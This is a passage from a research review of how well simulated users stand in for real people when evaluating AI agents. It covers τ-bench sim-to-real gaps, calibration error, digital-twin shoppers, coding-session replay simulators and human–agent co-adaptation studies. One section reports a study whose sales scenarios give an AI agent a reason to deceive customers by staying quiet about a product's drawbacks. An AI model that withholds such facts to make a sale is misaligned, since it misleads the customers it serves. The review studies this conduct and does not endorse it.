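Shao and colleagues also classified the agents' mistakes in 150 sessions with simulated users and 150 with real ones. The types of mistake that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (rank correlation 0.803). Communication failures were the most common type in both, appearing in 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. But failures to understand the tools and limits of the task environment appeared in 13% of simulated sessions and 28% of real ones, so developers who relied on the simulation would have underestimated how often they occur.

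Programmers often inspect an agent's work without doing much of it themselves. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, they push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 109 of 11,260 such sessions and turned them into repeatable tasks. After each turn by the agent, a simulated user receives a summary of what the agent did and which files it changed, then either sends a message or stays silent. The simulated user can't edit files or interrupt the agent.

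Wu and colleagues count how often the user has to correct the agent, with a gentle nudge counting as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks and needed 1.38 corrections on average, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. Some of this correlation comes from the study's design. The scoring goals and the conditions for the user to speak up are both drawn from the same recorded session, so an agent that ignores a requirement is likely to lose points and trigger a complaint.

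### Personas, and forty shoppers with doubles

The easiest way to simulate a user is to give a general model a description of someone. In Mei's case, researchers wrote her goal and mood, and the model supplied everything else from its general training. Nobody observed how a real customer in debt returns a bottle. The method assumes that the model will act as such a person would. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, doubt this because developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, and customers are often neither.

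A language model should simulate a user better when it is given a description of a real person. Sun and colleagues asked 40 people about their background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine, then had them shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Each person had one practical task, such as finding a monitor, and one more enjoyable task, such as finding an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers then gave their answers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played a "digital twin" of each person and did the same tasks on the same website. This produced 80 human sessions and 80 simulated ones.

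The doubles resembled people in some ways. They sent an average of 2.1 messages per session, compared with 1.9 for people, and like people, they usually began by naming a product and a budget. In the survey afterwards, their ratings of Rufus for coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness and trust did not differ significantly from people's.

But the doubles shopped differently. They clicked on more recommendations than the people did (1.9 against 1.2) and more suggested questions (0.78 against 0.13). The average similarity between a person's sequence of actions and their double's was 0.11, where 1 means identical. They chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. People might not choose the same product twice either, so asking some participants to shop again a few weeks later would show how much agreement to expect.

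Sun and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.9 for predicting whether someone would buy. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the doubles predicted, and a perfect score is 1. However, every participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1.

The similar ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers built the doubles partly from records of participants' sessions and their feedback afterwards, so the doubles may have had clues to the answers they were supposed to predict. Even so, the doubles rarely complained, whereas one person was frustrated that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them the wrong clothes. People were also more satisfied than the doubles with the products they chose. The paper is inconsistent about whether people or doubles more strongly preferred Rufus to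 ordinary search.

Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated doubles for early feedback and keeping real people in the evaluation. That seems right for a company that wants to catch obvious problems in a new assistant before paying participants. The study gives almost no support for using doubles to predict what a particular customer will buy.

### Replaying a recorded session

Researchers can also base a simulated user on what a real person did. SWE-Together's simulated user keeps the original programmer's requests in their original order but adapts their timing to the new agent. This preserves the programmer's goals and objections, but it assumes that the old requests will still be enough when the new agent does something different.

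When Kim and colleagues ran this kind of simulator on 89 tasks, 96.1% of replays included at least one turn where the simulator let the agent carry on although the real user had stepped in. They used a language model to label these turns, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

Their alternative, SWE-WhatIf, uses a language model to infer, for each message, what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what prompted the request. The complaint about an early commit becomes a rule to object only if the agent commits early. Passive turns of this kind appeared in just 5.6% of its replays, but 52% included a request for work that the real user never asked for.

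SWE-WhatIf assumes that users were happy with anything they didn't object to, that they read everything the agent did, and that a new agent would not lead them to want anything new. So if the recorded agent never wrote comments in the code, the simulated user will ignore a new agent that fills the file with them, even if the real programmer would have hated it.

In SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues ranked five models with their simulator and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf and 0.60 for SWE-Together. Five models form only ten pairs, of which SWE-WhatIf ordered one differently from Agent Arena and SWE-Together two, so SWE-WhatIf's advantage is a single pair.

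A small study suggests that simulated users could also help programmers choose between agents. Sixteen programmers supplied their own sessions and read replays in which simulated versions of themselves worked with three different agents, without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen ranked the agents differently from how they had predicted, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Thirteen agreed that their simulated selves made requests and reacted as they would.

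### Training a model to be the user

UserLM-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, learned to write the user's next message in a conversation, whereas chatbots usually learn to write the assistant's reply. This is behavioural cloning with words in place of key presses. The model can learn how people phrase things, what they leave out and when they bring up something new. But like the Overcooked clones, it may do badly when an agent leads the conversation into situations its training data doesn't cover.

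A simulator that copies users' messages can also miss the reasons behind them. Someone who writes "fine, whatever" may be satisfied or may have given up. HumanLM, another trained simulator, is designed to represent the user's state of mind as well as the wording. According to Phan and colleagues, the method evaluates these inferred states against what the user wrote. It therefore assumes a message reveals enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one.

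MIMESIS draws on more information about users. Phan and colleagues first trained it on the user's side of human conversations. They then used ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the assistant's reply. From these reports they also drew up 13 patterns of behaviour, such as hiding what one is looking for, changing the requirements gradually, or refusing to clarify. In a further stage, the training procedure assigned each simulated customer a pattern and rewarded the model for showing it naturally and at a suitable moment.

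MIMESIS was built mainly as a training partner. With its parameters fixed, it played the user while an agent practised in eight environments. Another agent trained in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. MIMESIS also writes a private thought before each message, and turning these thoughts into coaching notes for the agent improved results further. Real participants would soon tire of explaining themselves after every message. But all nine test users were simulated, so, like the Overcooked clones, they may share weaknesses that an agent can exploit.

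Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested agents trained with simulated users on real people. They report that the agents could do even better with people, because people naturally offered helpful guidance. This seems to conflict with the complaint that simulated users are too cooperative, but the choice of tasks may explain it. Several of UserRL's tasks are guessing games, in which a person may enjoy giving hints, while a customer who wants a refund has less reason to help the agent.

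### Taking part and grading are different jobs

A simulated user can take part in a task by making requests, answering questions or editing the work, and it can also grade how well the agent did. In τ-bench, the language model only takes part, and ordinary code grades the agent. SWE-Together uses a separate model to grade, with goals that the researchers fixed before any agent attempted the task. Most of UserRL's environments use fixed rules to decide success, but in its persuasion game the agent succeeds by changing the simulated user's attitude, so the same model takes part and grades. The shopping doubles also did both, since they shopped and then filled in the survey.

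To take part well, a program must give the right information at the right time and make roughly the mistakes that people make. Grading requires it to recognise a good result, and a program can be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other. In one τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent recommended the wrong one, and the customer agreed without checking its features. The database check still caught the mistake. Yao and colleagues add that real customers have lapses like this, so the simulated customer may have behaved realistically.

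The agent can also pass despite breaking the shop's policy. If it returns Mei's water bottle before she has agreed, the database still ends up exactly as it should be. A more lifelike simulation of Mei would not change the result.

Correct grading can also lead to the wrong conclusion about an agent. If a simulated traveller forgets to mention a budget of $500 and the agent books a trip for $700, the grader correctly marks the trip as too expensive, but the agent had no way of knowing the budget. Researchers have to compare simulated travellers with real ones to find such cases, whereas they can check the grader by asking people to judge the same finished trips. An accurate database check therefore doesn't show that simulated customers behaved like real ones. If they are too polite, for example, a benchmark's scores may still be right, as long as the politeness doesn't change what the agent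 does.

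## Whether simulated users give the results that people give

Researchers can test whether habits such as politeness change an agent's results by giving real people the tasks that simulated users normally do, while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. In 2026, two teams did this with τ-bench, where a customer asks an agent to change an order or a booking and a program checks the final database. Both found a sim-to-real gap, a difference between results with simulated people and with real ones. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which model plays the customer and which people take part.

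### One agent with four simulated customers

An agent's score can depend on which model plays the user, a problem that appears even without human participants. *Lost in Simulation* ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, and the scores with the two Claude models had standard deviations of more than three points, so the nine-point difference between them is probably real but not very precise.

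If a company makes its agent five points better and replaces an old user model with a newer one in the same month, the score might rise by 14 points or fall by four. Either way, the company wouldn't know how much its own work had improved the agent. The newer model may be better at playing a customer. Its training data may also have included τ-bench's tasks, which the researchers say they can't rule out.

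### How errors can cancel out

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and chose 18 of the retail tasks for them. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer, then took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

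The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. With simulated customers it had averaged 50%, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of tasks at every level from 0% to 100%. A gap of five points sounds tolerable, but it hides larger errors in opposite directions. To measure these, the researchers calculated the calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *i* is a group of tasks of similar difficulty, hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on those tasks, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations.

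Suppose a benchmark has an easy group and a hard group of tasks, and people had half their conversations in each. On the easy tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 70% with people. On the hard tasks, it succeeds 20% of the time with simulated users and 40% with people. Both averages are 55%, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. A developer who trusted the simulation would expect the agent to fail 10% of easy tasks, but with people it fails 30%.

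For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points, and more than half of it came from two of the six groups. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

### Luck in the hardest tasks

The result for the hardest tasks needs some caution because each task was grouped using only five trial runs. Suppose the agent would complete a task with 20% of simulated customers in the long run. It would still have about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. If the agent then succeeded with 20% of people, the simulation would appear to be wrong by 20 points, even though the long-run rates are identical.

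This is regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for an extreme result, part of that result is usually luck, so the next measurement tends to be less extreme. Tasks in the 100% group have the same problem in the other direction.

The effect can be large. Suppose every task had a true success rate of 50% with both kinds of customer. If the tasks were sorted by their success rate over five runs and three were taken from each level, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of 30 points. Real tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so the effect in this study must be smaller, but it probably explains some of the gap in the 0% group.

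Another of the study's results fits this explanation. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 of them moved to a different difficulty level. Five runs of an unpredictable conversation could easily produce many of those moves by chance, though politeness might matter that much. The researchers could check by running the original simulator another five times and comparing people with the new runs.

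Luck is a poor explanation for the lower score with people in the 60% group. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 tasks with the same user model, so new runs should, if anything, have raised the group's score slightly, but the score with people was 21 points lower. The group had only three tasks, though, so one awkward task could account for much of the difference. Without the suspicious 0% group, the agent averaged 60% with simulated customers and about 48% with people. On those tasks, at least, the simulated customers seem to have been too easy.

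### Whose results the simulation matches

In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

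Regression to the mean can't easily explain this difference, because both groups are compared with the same simulated runs. Those runs give one set of success rates, which can't match both groups when their results are 11 points apart. The simulated average of 50% is very close to the result for speakers of Standard American English.

We know less about why the agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. With them, it more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details (in 39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%), which suggests that it misunderstood what they wanted. But the groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the comparison can't show whether the wording of their messages caused the errors. The gap between the groups was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4% against 52.1%, but only 22 speakers of the dialect were that old.

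Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 43.5% of the time in Kenya, 43.7% in Nigeria and 46.2% in India, and the differences were not statistically significant. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The researchers regrouped the tasks after each change, so chance may again explain part of these shifts.

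### Mistakes by customers and mistakes by role-players

The same researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was to blame. In the human conversations, they blamed the customer for 62.2% of failures and the agent for 24.5%. In the simulated ones, they blamed the customer for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work mainly on the agent's mistakes, and might neglect how it handles confused customers.

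But the study may have confused some participants. They had to read instructions about User b63, who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, or to exchange only a thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. A participant can easily forget one of these conditions. Someone who really wants a clicky keyboard won't forget that, although they may forget their order number or change their mind. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect that language models follow written instructions better than people do, which doesn't tell a shop how its customers behave.

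### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested many more simulators. They recruited 451 people in the United States, who together completed each of τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. When general-purpose models played the customer, it did better with most of them, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents and attribute it to the way simulated customers talk.

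People were often curt. About 29.0% of their messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer. They used polite words such as "please" in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% against 7.3%) and more often suggested trying something else (19.1% against 8.4%). When things went wrong, people were more likely than GPT-4o to complain or repeat themselves.

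In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

It seems plausible that customers like this make an agent's job easier, but the study doesn't test which habits matter. On 50 tasks, the researchers tried to change several at once by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. Its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the results got worse, with the calibration error rising from 18 points to 29.

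The human baseline also depends on which participants the researchers count. They used GPT-5 to judge whether participants had played the role and answered the survey properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected nine of the 11 that a researcher considered poor, along with six of the 40 good ones. Removing careless participants probably raised the success rate with people. If actual customers are equally careless, the true gap is larger than 14 points, but if the carelessness came from having to play a part, the researchers were right to remove those participants.

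Incomplete information matters more when someone is asking about chest pain than about an air purifier. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Language models given the written scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The researchers also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict how badly the real conversations would go. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a simulated patient that readily volunteers its symptoms would be a poor test of that.

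### Behaving like people and giving the same results

Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores, each out of 100, into a single index. Four of the scores compare simulated and real customers on their communication style, the information they give, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

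The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one batch of participants with another, so that is a more realistic target than 100. The table shows some of the results.

| Customer | Communication style | Information given | Reaction to errors | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another batch of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
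| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 48.9 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes of all 31 simulators, but its calibration error is the same as that between two batches of people. The agent succeeds with it about as often as with people, on both easier and harder tasks, even though it doesn't talk like a customer. GPT-5.1 behaves more like a person but gives less accurate success rates. Of the five simulators with the lowest calibration errors, three have an index below 62.

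A researcher who only needs a success rate should therefore look at the calibration error and largely ignore the index. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the overall success rates, so the "easy mode" can't have inflated the agent's success with GPT-4o by much more than its calibration error of 9.6 points. The index matters more to someone training an agent to deal with blunt customers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give the agent hardly any practice with them.

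The calibration errors in this study are less vulnerable to regression to the mean than those in *Lost in Simulation*, because this study measures each task's difficulty as an average over all the simulators. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points in this study and 15.1 in *Lost in Simulation*. Some of the difference may be due to chance in the earlier study's groups, but the two studies also used different agents, tasks and participants.

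The index is rather arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues compare how often people and a simulator do something by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. In the 50-task test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and the standard simulator never did, which gives a score of zero. A difference too small for most agents to detect thus lowers the score more than being polite about three times as often as people. The scores also compare average rates, so a simulator could score well even if its customers were nearly identical. These problems cast little doubt on the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, but a difference of two or three points between simulators means little.

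More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. OpenAI's models tended to improve, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Special training didn't solve the problem either, as the four models trained to act as users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

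### When the customer is happy and the check says no

All these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the database. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the tasks that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the tasks that passed it.

Taken at face value, this means people were slightly more likely to be satisfied when the agent failed the check than when it passed. But some dissatisfied customers had probably asked for something the company's policy doesn't allow, and the agent passed the check by correctly refusing them. When participants said that policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained why, the agent passed the check 81% of the time.

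Customers' satisfaction with failed conversations is harder to interpret. Customers can't see the database, so some may be satisfied only because they don't know that the agent refunded the wrong card. In other cases, the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the check counted as a failure. Some of τ-bench's tasks and checks also contain known errors. A researcher would have to read the failed conversations to find out how common each of these explanations is.

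Comparing 63.6% with 77.8% is still fair because people and simulated customers had the same tasks and faced the same check. The agent reached the required database state more often with some simulated customers than with people. This doesn't show that people would be satisfied less often than those figures suggest, because passing the check is only weakly related to satisfaction. People rated the conversations that passed and those that failed almost identically on overall quality, efficiency and whether the agent seemed human.

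Having the model rate the conversations doesn't solve this. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it gave more favorable ratings on nearly everything except whether the task had been completed. Its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for wanting to use the agent again. A company that relied on these ratings could easily conclude that customers liked an agent they would rather not use.

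### When simulation points to the wrong cause

If simulated users scored every agent ten points too high, researchers could subtract the ten points. Simulation would be a more serious problem if it led them to change the wrong thing about the agent. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, looked for this problem in situations where the person and the AI have partly different goals. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o on both sides, and repeated the experiment with 290 people.

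In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager, and each side gets points for the outcome. In the high-stakes version, every point one side gains is a point the other loses. In the low-stakes version, the starting date matters less to the candidate than to the manager. A candidate who gives up the earliest date loses 800 points, while the manager gains 2,400. If the manager then offers $5,000 more in salary, which is worth 1,500 points, the candidate gains 700 points overall and the manager gains 900.

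The other three scenarios give the AI a reason to deceive. In one, a sales agent can sell a more expensive product by keeping quiet about whether it suits the customer.

The researchers varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability and ability to work out what the user was thinking. They also varied its transparency by sometimes showing the user its private reasoning. They set each simulated user's extraversion and agreeableness (roughly, the tendency to be cooperative and considerate) to high or low, and measured the same traits in real participants with a questionnaire.

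In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidates' personalities had the largest effects, and the agent's characteristics made little difference. Extraverted candidates were warmer, and agreeable ones scored fewer points. With real participants, the agent's characteristics mattered most, especially its transparency. In both versions of the negotiation, these participants felt they had achieved less and rated the agent as less truthful when it showed its reasoning.

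A designer who had only the simulations might therefore focus on adapting the agent to different personalities and treat transparency as a minor detail, even though transparency would have mattered more with people.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds. Transparency was already prominent in the simulated deception scenarios. The study was also poorly suited to detecting effects of agreeableness in people, because only 25 of the 290 participants were low in it, and in one scenario only two of 58 were. The researchers made half of the simulated users low in agreeableness, probably lower than most people who score just below the middle of a questionnaire. That alone would probably make personality matter more in the simulations, even if the model imitated each type of person perfectly.

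The evidence on transparency is better because the researchers changed the agent in the same way in both experiments. With simulated customers in the sales scenario, transparency lowered the agent's truthfulness (as rated by a language model), how much customers learned, and how well they did financially. With people, it raised all three, but they thought the transparent agent was less truthful. This makes some sense, because a customer who reads an agent's deliberations about whether to mention a drawback learns that the agent considered hiding it.

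These effects are still uncertain. The 290 people were spread over five scenarios and five versions of the agent, or about 12 people per combination. Cohen and colleagues used only one family of models, and their method doesn't give significance tests. A larger study of the sales scenario alone, with and without visible reasoning, would show whether the reversal is real.

### Simulated users can also be too difficult

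Several results show that simulated users can be harder for an agent than people are. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with all four models trained to act as users or to sound human than with people. The researchers think this is because those models have trouble following complicated instructions, not because they are realistically demanding. The agent fails when a simulated customer loses track of what it was supposed to ask for.

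Qian and colleagues had five real users play two guessing games with models that had trained with simulated users. In one game, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of. The smaller model solved 61% of the 41 puzzles with GPT-4o as the user and 78% with people, a difference of seven puzzles. The larger model solved 56% with GPT-4o and 78% with people, a difference of nine. In the other game, where the model has to uncover the hidden twist in a story, the smaller model scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

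The logs show how much people's hints helped. GPT-4o usually replied "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while one person wrote, "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". If the researchers had told GPT-4o to give hints, or told people not to, much of the difference might have disappeared. With so few players, it's also hard to know how generous people in general would be with hints. Still, the result shows that scores don't always fall when real users replace simulated ones.

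Even with recent models, results still depend on who plays the user. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (November 2026), Zheng, Ma and colleagues tested assistants that watch a person and guide them through tasks such as cooking a cheeseburger. The simulated user does the cooking, so the assistant can succeed only if the user understands its advice and acts on it. For 90 cooking episodes, the researchers kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant and changed the model that played the user.

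| Model playing the cook | Finished in time | Finished at all | Words spoken by the cook per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

Most of the range from 2.2% to 28.9% comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which finished only two episodes in time and talked about twice as much as the others. It is much smaller than the other models, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that it had trouble following the complex instructions for playing a cook. The other three finished between 19 and 26 of their 90 episodes in time, a difference that could be due to chance. If we ignore the deadline, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash swap places in the ranking.

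A small change in the user model may also affect results. In a separate training experiment, a small assistant succeeded in 33.3% of episodes with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the cook and 64.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the same 30 scenarios. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the evaluations differed in other ways. But if most of the difference comes from the user model, an ordinary update to that model can nearly double an assistant's score. Training also helped less with the newer cook, adding 3.3 points instead of 8.9.

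At set points, the software takes over and makes these simulated cooks forget a step, use the wrong ingredient or serve raw food. This keeps them from being too easy to assist, as τ-bench's customers seem to be. But the researchers decide how often the cooks make these mistakes, so an assistant's success rate depends partly on that choice. To predict success in a real kitchen, they would need to know how often people make each mistake.

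The researchers also had 45 people try three assistants each in the cooking game. The grades that language models gave the assistants matched people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is fairly good evidence for the grading. The simulated users resembled people in some ways, such as how often they asked for guidance and how long their messages were. But they spoke to the assistant far more often than people did, possibly because the software kept prompting them for anything they wanted to say. An assistant that waits for questions might therefore do well with simulated users but be of little use to a person who burns the patty without asking for help.

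## Whether proxies learn and adapt as people do

A person who burns the patty in one session will probably watch it more closely in the next. They may also notice that the assistant speaks only when asked something, and start asking it questions. A simulated cook that begins every session from the same instructions won't make either change.

Whether a proxy learns and adapts as people do may not matter much in a study of performance, but in collaborative learning it probably matters more than anything else about the proxy, because the person and the agent change together. If the proxy can't change, an agent can do well by fitting itself to one set of habits. The researchers won't find out whether a person could learn to work with it, or what happens when both sides try to adjust at once.

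### Reacting during a game and learning between games

The Hanabi proxies keep the same parameters throughout testing, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as "one-sided adaptation". But they argue that "fixed neural parameters do not imply static behaviour". They say the proxies take the game's history as input, so after an unexpected move, a proxy will account for its partner's use of a different convention.

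The proxies can react to a partner, but it is less certain that they can work out a stranger's convention. They had little practice with anything but the H-Group conventions, so a proxy might register that a hint was odd without getting any better at interpreting it. Researchers could test this by pairing a proxy with an agent that always uses a certain hint in an unusual way, and seeing whether the proxy responds better to the tenth such hint than to the first.

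The proxy's history also covers only the current game, so in the last of an entrant's 1,000 games it has no more information about the agent's habits than it had in the first. A person who had watched a bot discard its fifth card after every colour hint would probably notice the pattern within a few games.

Most Overcooked studies have the same limitation. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tests an agent that is meant to adapt to its partner, but the cloned partner stays fixed. In the paper's study with people, participants scored 22% to 47% higher with this agent than with a rival agent. This is better evidence that the agent is a good partner, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the people adapted.

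Some researchers change the partner's behavior partway through a test, regardless of what the agent does. Wang and colleagues let CooT play a few games with one simulated partner, then replaced it with another that had different preferences, such as avoiding dishes. CooT took 3.67 games on average, and never more than six, to reach the score expected with the new partner. This is a reasonable test of recovery from a sudden change, but people often change because of what the agent does.

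Recordings of people can't respond either: a recorded pedestrian can't slow down when the model speeds up. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people control a pedestrian or a car approaching the same crossing. Players gained points for passing first and lost them for changing speed or colliding. The researchers then tested language models at 6,924 moments taken from these games. They used a network trained on the human games to estimate the risk of a collision, which partly makes up for the lack of a response, but they also ran live games with people. They had changed the pairings from trial to trial in the original games to limit learning, so the recordings show how people react to an unfamiliar partner but very little about how they get used to one.

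### How a fixed partner can pick the wrong agent

A small game shows why this can change a study's conclusion. Each evening, a person and an agent choose at the same moment whether to make soup or salad. They get one point if they choose the same dish and nothing otherwise.

| | Agent makes soup | Agent makes salad |
|---|---|---|
| **Person makes soup** | 1 | 0 |
| **Person makes salad** | 0 | 1 |

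They play ten times. The person starts with soup and switches dishes only after a mismatch, with probability *p*. The choice is between two agents that both start with salad. The copying agent then makes whatever the person made last time, while the stubborn agent keeps making salad.

After a mismatch, the person switches with probability p and stays put with probability 1 − p. The copying agent matches the person in the next game if the person stays put, and the stubborn agent matches if the person switches. If q is an agent's probability of matching after a mismatch, its expected score over ten games is the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^k for k from 1 to 9.

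| Chance that the person switches after a mismatch | Copying agent | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed partner) | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.0 |

The copying agent looks nearly perfect with a fixed partner, while the stubborn one looks useless. The result reverses with a partner who always switches, because the copying agent and the partner swap dishes every evening and never match. If the ten evenings are separate games, a proxy that starts each game afresh can produce only the results in the top row, however well it reacts within a game.

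Even if a proxy can learn to some extent, researchers have to find out how readily people switch, because a proxy that switches 20% of the time and one that switches 80% favour different agents.

### Seven people and a tilting tray

The best way to see how people and agents change together is to let both learn. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) attached a square tray to a robot arm. Each participant worked with an agent to roll a ball through a gap between two walls and into a hole near one corner. The participant controlled the tray's tilt in one direction by tilting a smaller tray by hand, and the agent controlled its tilt in the other, so neither could complete the task alone. A trial lasted up to 40 seconds. The agent received a reward of +10 when the ball reached the hole and −1 at all other steps, and had to discover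 where the hole was.

Seven people each played 80 trials, starting with a copy of the same partly trained agent, which could send the ball in roughly the right direction but couldn't get it past the walls. The software updated each person's copy after every trial, so the seven agents gradually diverged. The researchers then stopped updating the agents. Each person played ten trials with their own agent, ten with each of four agents that other people had trained, and ten more with their own, without knowing which was which.

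The average success rate rose during training and was starting to level off by the end, but some pairs did much better than others. In the final test with their own agents, three people did consistently well, two were middling and two did badly. One of the last two did as well as anybody with an agent that someone else had trained, so these two were not simply bad at the game. With another such agent, the three best players did much worse than with their own, while three of the other four did better.

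Shafti and colleagues also fed over a million possible situations to each agent and compared the outputs. People tended to do better with agents that behaved like their own. The researchers take this as a sign that each agent came to represent the person who trained it. Another explanation is that people do better with whatever they have practised with, and seven people are too few to tell which is right. Either way, people who started with identical agents ended up with partnerships of very different quality. Researchers who trained the agent with one average proxy would have seen only one of these outcomes.

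A rising score doesn't show whether the person, the agent or both learned, either. Suppose new pairs succeed in 20% of trials and trained pairs in 80%. Researchers could pair the trained agents with new people, and the trained people with the original agent. If those pairs succeed in 35% and 40% of trials respectively, the agent's learning alone adds 15 points and the person's alone adds 20. The remaining 25 points appear only when both have learned. With a proxy that stays a beginner, the researchers would see only 15 of the 60 points.

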